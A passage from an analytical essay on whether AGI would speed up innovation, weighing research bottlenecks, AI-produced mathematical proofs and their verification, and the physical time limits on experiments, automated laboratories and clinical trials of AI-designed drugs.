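Jones also gives historical examples. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, and data analysis is a large part of an economist's work. If tasks could easily replace one another, this software should have made economics advance explosively. Jones does not think it did, although he admits that nobody quite knows how to measure progress in economics. Telescopes and microscopes have also enormously improved human sight, but cosmologists still don't know what dark matter is.

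This argument is persuasive for tools that do one task, but weaker for AGI, which would by definition handle most kinds of mental work. A better comparison would be a machine that took over many different research tasks at once, but history has no clear example of one.

The share of tasks open to AI also varies between fields and between stages of the same project. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, contrast biology, which is rich in data, with physics, where observations that contradict existing theory are scarce. They also contrast strong design aids such as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, with subtler tools for generating research questions. Jones agrees that AlphaFold is a huge achievement but does not expect it to make cancer drug discovery ten times as fast, because so many experimental steps remain after a protein's shape is known.

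### Whether intelligence can find a way around

Amodei accepts that bottlenecks exist, and lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do or that have to accompany it.

1. The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. Data may be missing, as in particle physics.
3. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even very powerful AI could forecast the motion of three bodies under gravity only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
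4. People impose constraints through laws, habits and the requirements of clinical trials. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
5. Physical laws set absolute limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer needs a minimum amount of energy to erase a bit of information.

He answers the bottleneck objection by arguing that most of these limits loosen with time, though physical laws do not. The limits would hold AI back severely at first, but over the years intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", even if it never removes them completely. Researchers might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator to collect the missing data, or improve the science so that clinical trials can be smaller and cheaper.

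In Jones's terms, Amodei is predicting that γ will rise and that the existing machines will improve. He imagines AI as a virtual biologist that does everything biologists do, including inventing new methods, and he insists that it is a mistake to picture it as a tool for analysing data. If he is right, γ for human tasks in biology could come close to 1, and most of the remaining limit would come from the equipment and the organisms.

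Research bottlenecks have eased before. The cost of reading a genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude within a few decades, and work that once needed an international project is now routine. Amodei argues that biology's major discoveries matter so much because they overcome its complexity and shortage of data. Most of them were new tools, so they made slow steps faster for all later researchers.

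However, finding a way around a bottleneck is a research project with its own bottlenecks. Researchers have to compare a new test in a dish with the animal experiments it replaces before they can rely on it. A new accelerator takes years to build. New tools can also create new work for people. Bronwyn Hall, in a discussion of the paper that Jones cites, observes that computers transformed central tasks in particle physics, but people still performed a large share of the important tasks. If that happened with AI, γ would rise more slowly than the list of automated tasks suggests.

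Amodei mostly imagines AI at the level of the best humans, only faster. A reader quoted in the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that there is no reason why progress should stop there. In Jones's model, surpassing that level would add little by itself, since the ceilings already assume infinite productivity. It would help a great deal if smarter systems could do tasks that less capable ones could not do at all, or could show that a slow step was unnecessary. Amodei and those who stress bottlenecks therefore disagree mainly about how quickly greater intelligence widens the range of tasks that AI can do.

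### Programmers who write more and release little more

Researchers can measure this effect in software because GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, records many stages of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2025. The tools span three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, later tools write and edit code under the developer's supervision, and the most recent tools work alone on tasks the developer assigns. The study compares each adopter with a similar developer who did not adopt the tool and was equally active in the same week a year earlier.

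Together, the three generations raised the number of commits by 180%. A commit is a bundle of related changes that a developer saves with a short description. The number of projects that developers contributed to rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, the finished versions that people can install, by only 30%. Lines of code increased the most, to about 17 times their earlier level, although some of the increase may only be because AI writes longer code.

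Autocomplete is the cleanest test because it helps with only one stage, writing code. It raised lines of code by 228%, files changed by 51%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Demirer and colleagues use this pattern to estimate how easily the output of one stage can replace human effort at the next. Their estimate, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, corresponds to a θ of −3, which means stronger bottlenecks than in Jones's median field. By their estimates, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59% if people put no more effort into that stage, and autocomplete had already raised it by 51%.

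Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and they may have done so just as they were getting busier. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Those developers' commits rose by 23% in the long run, far less than after people adopted AI agents, so the timing of adoption probably explains only a small part of the effect. The 30% rise in releases could understate the gain, because a release can contain more improvements than it used to and the study has no direct measure of software quality.

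However, app store data show little sign of a large hidden gain. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the new apps together attracted no more use in their first three months than earlier ones had. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps were worse or people had no extra time to try them.

Results from the later tools show that the bottleneck can move. Supervised agents raised the number of files changed by 187%, far above the 59% limit implied by the autocomplete figures, because they also help with the stages after coding. They raised releases by 20%, about twice as much as autocomplete did. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages. Amodei predicts the same in his reply. This should happen more easily in software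 than in most fields, since the remaining stages are mostly reviewing, testing and deciding what to build, which can all be done on a computer.

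## Research that can be done entirely inside a computer

If AGI would make innovation faster than ever, mathematics and theoretical computer science should speed up first. Research in these fields doesn't require growing cells or following patients, and a computer can store the problem, search for an answer and often check it. In Jones's model, AI could take over nearly every task in these fields, which would remove the limit on how much they could speed up.

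### Proposing, checking and revising

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, shows how such research works. A person supplies a problem and a program that scores proposed solutions. A language model generates a change to existing code, and the computer runs the changed code and scores the result. The best versions become starting points for further changes. The loop can run for as long as someone pays for the computing.

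One of AlphaEvolve's results was a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve's takes 48, which *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes as the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. The reduction from Strassen's method is only 2%, but it compounds when a program splits a large matrix into smaller and smaller blocks and uses the method at every level. For matrices with 4,096 rows, it reaches about 12%. Anyone can easily check the result by expanding the 48 products and confirming that they give the right answer.

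The degree–diameter problem also suits this kind of search. It asks for the largest network in which no point has more than a given number of links and every point can reach every other within a given number of steps. With three links and two steps, the answer is ten points. For most larger values nobody knows the answer, so a public table lists the largest network found so far for each of 126 combinations. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in 2026 up to 7 October, spread over 80 of the 126 entries, so at least 112 replaced a network found earlier the same year. He warns that the table's history is incomplete and that the figures do not prove that AI caused the burst.

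Mathematical proofs can be checked in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in steps so small that a computer can verify each one. An AI system can submit a proof, see where Lean rejects it and try again. People still have to check that the statement in the code is the one they meant to prove, because Lean confirms only that it follows from the axioms.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that an accompanying proof in ordinary language is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model's Lean version used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so Lean accepted it even though the written proof was wrong.

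### From single problems to thousands

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Erdős also left thousands of other questions that AI systems can try.

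OpenAI followed this with ten more results, at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Experts also told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

A larger release on 6 October is better evidence, because OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. That is a high rate for problems nobody had solved, especially since the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Nearly every result came from a single agent responding to a single prompt, according to *OpenAI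 releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express.

However, OpenAI chose the problems, and some of the results are partial progress. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that only about a third of the results came with formal proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. Even if half of those turned out to be wrong, hundreds would remain. The simplest way to measure the rate of innovation is to count discoveries, and by that measure mathematics probably did advance at an unprecedented rate in 2026.

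### What the Navier–Stokes proof establishes

The most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, sets out the official terms, which ask for a proof of any one of four statements:

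- A and B hold that if no external force acts on the fluid, every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever. A is about unbounded space and B about space that repeats periodically.
- C and D hold, for the same two kinds of space, that some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force together have no solution that stays smooth forever.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem. In its proof, a smooth force drives a fluid from rest to a singularity while the fluid's energy stays finite. Some reports say that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, while Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* says that it solved the "forced version". Both are correct, because proving C alone satisfies the official terms. But A and B, which concern fluids with no external force,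 could still be true, because the proof doesn't show whether such fluids can develop singularities. A singularity without any force would also have proved C, since zero counts as a smooth force.

A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify the Lean version. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million dollars.

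People steered the work throughout. OpenAI's staff began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from the other prize problems. Later they passed each group's most useful insights to the others.

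The underlying strategy also came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had learned to build singularities by combining infinitely many smooth layers. The flaw in their method was that the combined force might not be smooth, and the AI's main contribution appears to have been fixing this.

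Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using the same strategy, with help from several AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI denies having seen their work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

### What outsiders have confirmed since

Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with the Lean code and found that they differ. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version requires five. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean and is proved by a different argument. They claim only that Lean has not verified the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics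 does not add up*. The theorem therefore looks secure, but the 166-page written proof still needs ordinary review.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, which outsiders have examined to very different degrees. One refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3SAT. The task is to find true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis, from 1999, held that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(ε*n*) for some fixed ε above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both produced algorithms that need only

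$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. Since log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, no fixed ε works and the hypothesis is false. But the ratio shrinks extremely slowly. Using logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant that the O conceals, it is still 0.97 for a million variables and 0.46 for 10¹⁰⁰. Lean accepted OpenAI's proof, and in November a group at MIT published Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, which takes the refutation as settled and builds on it.

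The second result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI declared itself satisfied on 10 November. The physicists had checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the right problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published. A mathematical advisory panel that OpenAI set up had recommended against giving selected people early access, partly because a company could use their reputations to gain credibility, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

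If correct, the third result would settle the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture concerns how much space is needed to turn a thin needle around. OpenAI published the model's output for experts to examine, and in early November they had only begun.

### Choosing, checking and absorbing results

DeBardeleben argues that when reasoning becomes abundant, other things hold science back, including choosing questions and establishing which answers to trust. He calls this "scarcity inversion". He also raises the objection that both of these tasks involve reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier too.

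The objection has so far been right about checking proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and by November the company said it could do this in 30 hours. A start-up, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof so long that no one person had fully understood it. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts are satisfied with the work, and that Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while doing it. Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks, published only in May 2026, had been full of mistakes.

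Choosing questions is harder to automate because no program can score the answer. The agents in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) propose conjectures, which other agents referee. If a referee raises a serious objection, for instance that the conjecture is unimportant, an agent from a different family of models checks the objection on a budget of $2. So machines can already make such judgements cheaply, but not necessarily reliably. DeBardeleben cites a test in which the best automatic method for ranking hypotheses was far from reliable, even though all the hypotheses came from published work.

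Absorbing the results may be the slowest part, because other mathematicians have to understand a proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof he received from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read", and he apologised for the quality of one of their own papers. Some results are easier to absorb. Hundreds of papers had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that various problems are hard. Within weeks of its refutation, Brunner and colleagues showed that slightly weaker forms of many of those conclusions still hold if researchers instead assume a similar hypothesis from 1990. They could do this quickly because they needed to know only the new algorithm's running time, not how it works.

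If AI systems can build on one another's proofs, human understanding need not limit the rate of discovery, but it would still limit how much of the new mathematics people could use or direct. Use also lags behind discovery because many theorems have no application. The Navier–Stokes singularity has no immediate practical consequences, because real fluids consist of molecules and are not perfectly smooth. AlphaEvolve's improvements to chip circuits, which Genewein and colleagues mention, come closer to innovation in the full sense.

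### Whether AI can create new concepts

All of these results use existing concepts to answer questions that people had already asked. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that current AI is not set up to go further, a limit also called the "abstraction barrier". In a paradigm shift, scientists replace a field's concepts with simpler ones whose consequences nobody has explored. James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations, which also implied undetected waves that later made radio possible. A system trained on the measurements of his day might have predicted all those measurements perfectly without ever revealing the waves.

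The essay's other main example is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in Victorian London and found they were most common on low ground. He blamed bad air, which he thought collected there, but the cause was contaminated water from the Thames. An AI system trained on his records would have found subtler patterns but also missed the cause, because Farr had organised the data around air. The essay warns of a "hypernormal science" that gets ever better at prediction and worse at producing new kinds of question.

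This argument is about systems trained to predict a fixed set of data. It applies less well to an AI system that can try a proof, learn from Lean that it fails and try another, because a proof can succeed without resembling anything in the training data. Even so, the strongest results mostly fit the argument. Fefferman predicted in the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem that it would probably need "deep, new ideas", and the idea that departed most from standard methods came from Martínez-Zoroa's doctoral dissertation. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The refutations of Erdős's conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned what experts believed but did not change the concepts they use. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who attributes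 AI's most surprising results to superhuman patience and a command of many techniques, applied to approaches that people had dismissed as not worth their time.

A small experiment that DeBardeleben describes also supports the objection. An AI system generated and linked ideas for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts took it no further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections among them.

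The rate claim could hold for a long time despite this limit. Most human scientists never create a paradigm either, and much important work consists of carrying out known programmes. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that with "ten Balabans" people would have finished this part of it by the 1990s. If he is right, a shortage of researchers delayed the result by some thirty years. He thinks the other half of the problem is still far from solved, because there is no comparable earlier work to build on. If many fields are like this, progress would be very fast until AI had used up the existing ideas, and would then slow down. The objection is stronger against the claim that AGI would exceed humans in every context, which would be false if people remained better at creating concepts.

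To refute the objection, an AI system would have to introduce a new concept that researchers then used to solve problems unrelated to the original one. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof of Erdős's conjecture has already inspired further work, but a proof can do that without containing a new concept. The lack of an accepted example by November 2026 is weak evidence for the objection, since good concepts can take years to prove useful. Einstein's special relativity at first explained the known data about as well as Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory, which kept the ether, the medium thought to carry light. A quicker test would be to train a model only on texts from before 1905 and see whether it produces a theory without the ether, though there may be too little text from that period to train a capable model.

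## Experiments that take physical time

In most sciences, unlike mathematics, researchers have to wait for physical processes to finish. A biologist testing whether a drug extends the lives of mice has to wait for the mice to grow old. This is non-compressible time, the part of a project's duration that no skill or automation shortens. Researchers could shorten other delays that look just as fixed, such as those caused by queues or by slow methods that could be replaced. The larger the non-compressible share of the waiting, the more experiments weaken the claim that artificial general intelligence would innovate at an unprecedented rate.

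### A three-year project with AI

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, use a simple formula for the length of a project:

$$\text{total time} = \frac{\text{compressible time}}{\text{speed-up}} + \text{non-compressible time}$$

Amdahl's law applies to the length of a research project. Hebenstreit and colleagues imagine a biomedical project that takes 36 months, about the length of a PhD. Cognitive work, such as reading, planning and analysing data, takes 24 months. Laboratory work takes the other 12, including three in which the researchers can only wait for biological processes such as cell growth. Hebenstreit and colleagues then suppose that future AI does the cognitive work 100 times as fast and the physical work 25 times as fast. This AI would do expert-level research with little or no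 supervision, which is a higher bar than the median human level that defines AGI.

| What AI speeds up | Cognitive work (months) | Compressible laboratory work (months) | Biological waiting (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Laboratory work only | 24 | 0.4 | 3 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work only | 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 |

Faster thinking alone makes the project three times as fast, and speeding up both kinds of work makes it ten times as fast. Biological waiting then takes up 83% of the project instead of 8%, so even infinitely fast AI would save only another 18 days.

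The tenfold figure depends heavily on the biological waiting taking only three months. If it took a year, the same project would take 45 months without AI and 12.6 months with it, so AI would make it only 3.6 times as fast.

### Where the assumed speed-ups come from

Hebenstreit and colleagues found 20 reported speed-ups in 16 publications. Many were below threefold, and the researchers consider a twofold speed-up realistic for current AI across a whole project, which would cut the 36 months to 19.5. The others were much higher but applied to particular tasks under favourable conditions. One AI system wrote encyclopaedia-style articles in eight minutes, which human editors say takes them 10 to 40 hours. A robotic chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person who needs half a day for each. The assumed maximum speed-ups of 100 and 25 times come from this higher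 group.

The robot handled 16 samples at a time and worked around the clock, so it finished more experiments a day, but individual experiments did not necessarily take less time. A project in which each experiment depends on the result of the last would speed up by much less than 40-fold. Hebenstreit and colleagues note this difference between speed and throughput, and they warn that optimistic results may be more likely to be published.

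They also asked eight biomedical researchers, each of whom had led a project published in a prominent journal, whether the maximum speed-ups were plausible. The researchers' own projects had taken six years on average. All seven who answered the question thought a hundredfold speed-up was too high for designing experiments, and seven of the eight said the same about generating hypotheses. Seven also thought 25-fold was too high for carrying out experiments. The researchers were more open to faster paperwork, and four of seven found a hundredfold speed-up plausible for ethics approval.

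Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but their comments help to distinguish delays that extra staff could shorten from delays that are fixed. One wrote that taking blood from 200 people needs a definite amount of time, though more nurses could probably have collected it sooner. Another had measured an effect three months after a treatment, a wait that nobody could have shortened.

### Approvals and scarce instruments

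The 36-month calculation counts ethics approval and publication as cognitive work, so it makes them 100 times as fast too. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. If the project includes three months of ethics approval and four of peer review, and AI shortens neither, it would take 10.5 months instead of 3.6.

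Most of this delay is time that applications spend waiting for review. A clearer application shortens it a little, but an institution can shorten it more by paying for enough reviewers to consider many applications at once. AI could do much of the checking if the institution allowed it. Slow publication matters less than slow approval, because other researchers can read an early version of a paper while reviewers are still considering it, whereas an experiment on patients cannot begin until a committee approves it.

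Scarce instruments also cause queues, which are harder to shorten. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations reduce these to forty. The laboratory chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two. Better judgement about which two to measure makes the instrument time more valuable but doesn't add to it. A second instrument would add time, but some instruments, such as large telescopes, take years to build. Money can't hurry a rare natural event, such as a nearby supernova.

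AI can at least make fuller use of existing instruments. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that submitted measurement jobs in a chemistry laboratory, interpreted the data and flagged failed experiments, within limits that people had set. Such an agent can act on a result at night or at the weekend, when the instrument might otherwise be idle.

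### Automated laboratories

A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that decides what they should do next. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the software selects an experiment, turns it into instructions for the robots, analyses the results, and updates its model before selecting the next experiment.

Better software can reduce the number of rounds of experiments needed. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target pattern of light absorption. A language model matched the target in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments. This saved little time because each round of dye mixing takes only minutes, but the same reduction would save far more in a field where a round takes three months.

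A much larger project connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture produced a gram of protein for $422, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe.

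Each mixture reacted for about 20 hours. Testing them one at a time would have taken 67 years, but the laboratory ran them in six rounds, so the reactions took only five days of the six months. Much of the remaining time probably went on filling 480 plates, obtaining extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested and improving the bacterial extract. More equipment and staff could speed up all of these. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that "the bottleneck is iteration" in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories can remove it. This laboratory tested many mixtures in each iteration but completed only one iteration a month.

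GPT-5 was only partly responsible for the lower cost. After the third round, people improved the extract and the DNA in the mixtures, and they gave GPT-5 access to the internet and to the paper describing the previous best recipe. The project also optimised production of only one test protein. Its cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells that the robots had used for most of the search. Researchers who run thousands of miniature experiments at once still have to check the best results at a larger scale.

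The time it takes to make a material often depends on the method, so skill can shorten it. One automated system in Hebenstreit and colleagues' review sintered powders (heated them until they fused) in ten minutes instead of two to six hours. Identifying what the furnace has produced can take longer than making it. In 2023 the builders of A-Lab, an automated laboratory for inorganic materials, reported that it had made dozens of new compounds. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge in their *Author Correction* that other scientists questioned whether the measurements identified the compounds reliably and whether the compounds were new.

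The correction appeared in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). An online summary of the *Author correction* says that a new analysis confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. "Novel" now means new to the laboratory's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) therefore recommends describing A-Lab as having made its target compounds, without treating them as a settled discovery of new materials. A-Lab's robots made the compounds much faster than scientists could agree on what the laboratory had found.

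Prototypes of large machines take longer to make than powders. Engineers with enough money can build several versions at once, but they often need to test one before they know how to design the next. They can shorten an endurance test by running a part hotter or harder than normal, provided they know that the harsher conditions cause the same failures as years of ordinary use.

### Growth and disease

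Cells take time to divide, and tumours to develop. More money buys more animals and incubators but doesn't shorten each test.

Skilled researchers can sometimes save time by experimenting on a shorter-lived organism. Biologists who study ageing often use nematode worms, which live for a few weeks, because mice live for two or three years. The worms let them discard bad ideas quickly, but they still have to test the promising ones in mice and eventually in people. Simulations could also replace some of these experiments, if the existing data were good enough to build them.

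### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

The longest waits are in medicine, and drugs designed with AI are now subject to them. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to find a new target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the target to a candidate ready for further testing took about 18 months. Hebenstreit and colleagues put the usual time at five to six years or more, so AI may have saved about four years.

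An early trial then tested rentosertib's safety in 78 healthy people. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the next trial, a phase IIa study that gave 71 patients a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, mainly to check its safety. In the drug groups, 72% to 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% in the placebo group.

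The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. On average, this rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres with the placebo. These groups had only 18 and 17 patients, so the result is encouraging but weak. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a 95% range of slightly below zero to about 245 millilitres for the difference between the groups.

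The first patient in rentosertib's phase III trial, which has to confirm the drug's benefit in a larger group, received a dose in September 2026. Researchers plan to treat 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Wuyts, Kolb and colleagues (2016) note in *First Data on Efficacy and Safety of Nintedanib* that the phase III trials of nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, also lasted 52 weeks. AI shortened the search for rentosertib, but it has not shortened the treatment period in this trial.

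The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after phase III starts, under favourable conditions, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Treatment takes only one of those years. Most of the rest is presumably spent recruiting patients, analysing the results and getting approval. More centres and faster regulators could shorten all of these steps.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is further ahead. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that it outperformed both a placebo and an existing drug in two phase III trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, 33% and 25% of patients taking it had completely clear skin, compared with about 1% on the placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* adds that it later beat Sotyktu, a more recent rival, by more than 2.5 to one on the same measure.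 So at least one drug designed with AI has succeeded in phase III, though Takeda had not yet applied for approval when it announced the comparison.

### Better candidates and earlier signs

If AI designs better drugs, fewer trials will fail. Suppose a trial takes a year and one candidate in ten succeeds. A company that tests its candidates one at a time will wait ten years for a success on average. If AI raises the success rate to one in two, the average wait falls to two years, but the successful drug still takes a year to test.

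Zasocitinib's success is only limited evidence that AI can do this. It acts on the same protein as Sotyktu and another drug that has succeeded in phase III, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). Its designers therefore had good reason to think the approach would work. Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can choose a target, because earlier targets for pulmonary fibrosis had not led to effective treatments.

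Better drugs can also make trials smaller. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of the size of that benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Zasocitinib's effect was so large that a few dozen patients would have been enough to show that it beats a placebo. Testing a drug's safety still requires many patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand, a company has to treat about 3,000 people.

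Trials can sometimes measure an early biological marker instead of an outcome that takes years to observe. Patients with pulmonary fibrosis survive for three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a page from the hospital leading the rentosertib trials. Comparing survival could take years, so the phase III trial of rentosertib will measure the yearly loss of lung capacity.

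Such a marker can mislead. Nerandomilast is one of three approved drugs that slow the disease, according to the review *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Yet in its phase III trial, it had no effect on a combined measure of how soon patients suddenly worsened, were hospitalized with breathing problems or died. Somewhat fewer patients died at the higher dose, which is encouraging but not conclusive. To show that any marker predicts survival, researchers have to follow some patients for years. Old records can supply this evidence for familiar kinds of drug, but the marker may not predict survival for a drug that works in a new way.

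Markers are also a poor guide to late side effects. In one of the zasocitinib trials, the drug was already working better than the placebo after four weeks, but the trial ran for 60 weeks. A medicine that people take for decades may cause harm that appears only after years, and researchers cannot choose an early marker for a harm they have not thought of.

### Many experiments at once

In the opinion piece *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) expects biology to advance through trial and error on an industrial scale, with automated laboratories that run day and night. This points to a weakness in arguments that slow experiments would hold back innovation, because a long delay does not by itself make innovation slow. If every trial takes five years but companies start ten times as many each year, ten times as many results will arrive each year after the first five years.

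The number of patients limits how far this can go. About five million people have pulmonary fibrosis, which is enough in principle for thousands of trials the size of rentosertib's, but a disease with a thousand patients has only enough for three.

Parallel work also helps less when each experiment depends on the last. The early phases of drug testing protect the people in the later ones, so a company cannot safely run them all at the same time. According to *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026), Insilico has to begin again with a phase I trial of about 80 people for the inhaled form of rentosertib it is developing, even though the pill has already been through two phases.

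Researchers can sometimes save time by running every possible follow-up experiment at once instead of waiting for each result. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row. Each lasts three months and has two possible results, and the result determines which experiment comes next. Run one after another, they take two and a half years. A laboratory could finish in three months by starting every possible experiment on the first day, but it would have to run 1,023 experiments instead of ten. A huge AI workforce could design them all, although somebody would still have to provide the animals and equipment. The method fails if a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a new strain of mouse, or if an experiment has a result that nobody anticipated.

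Even with better candidates, early markers and parallel work, a study of late side effects must last as long as those effects take to appear. Chains of such studies are the most serious obstacle to achieving a century of progress in a decade. A field that advances through successive five-year studies can complete only two of them in a decade, compared with twenty in a century, however many other studies run in parallel. AGI could still innovate at an unprecedented rate, because running enough good studies in parallel would produce more new treatments each year than ever before.

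## How much can be worked out from existing data

Researchers can skip an experiment if the data they already have contain the answer. If a more intelligent system could answer most questions from existing data, slow experiments would be a much smaller obstacle to innovation at an unprecedented rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued for something close to this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008).

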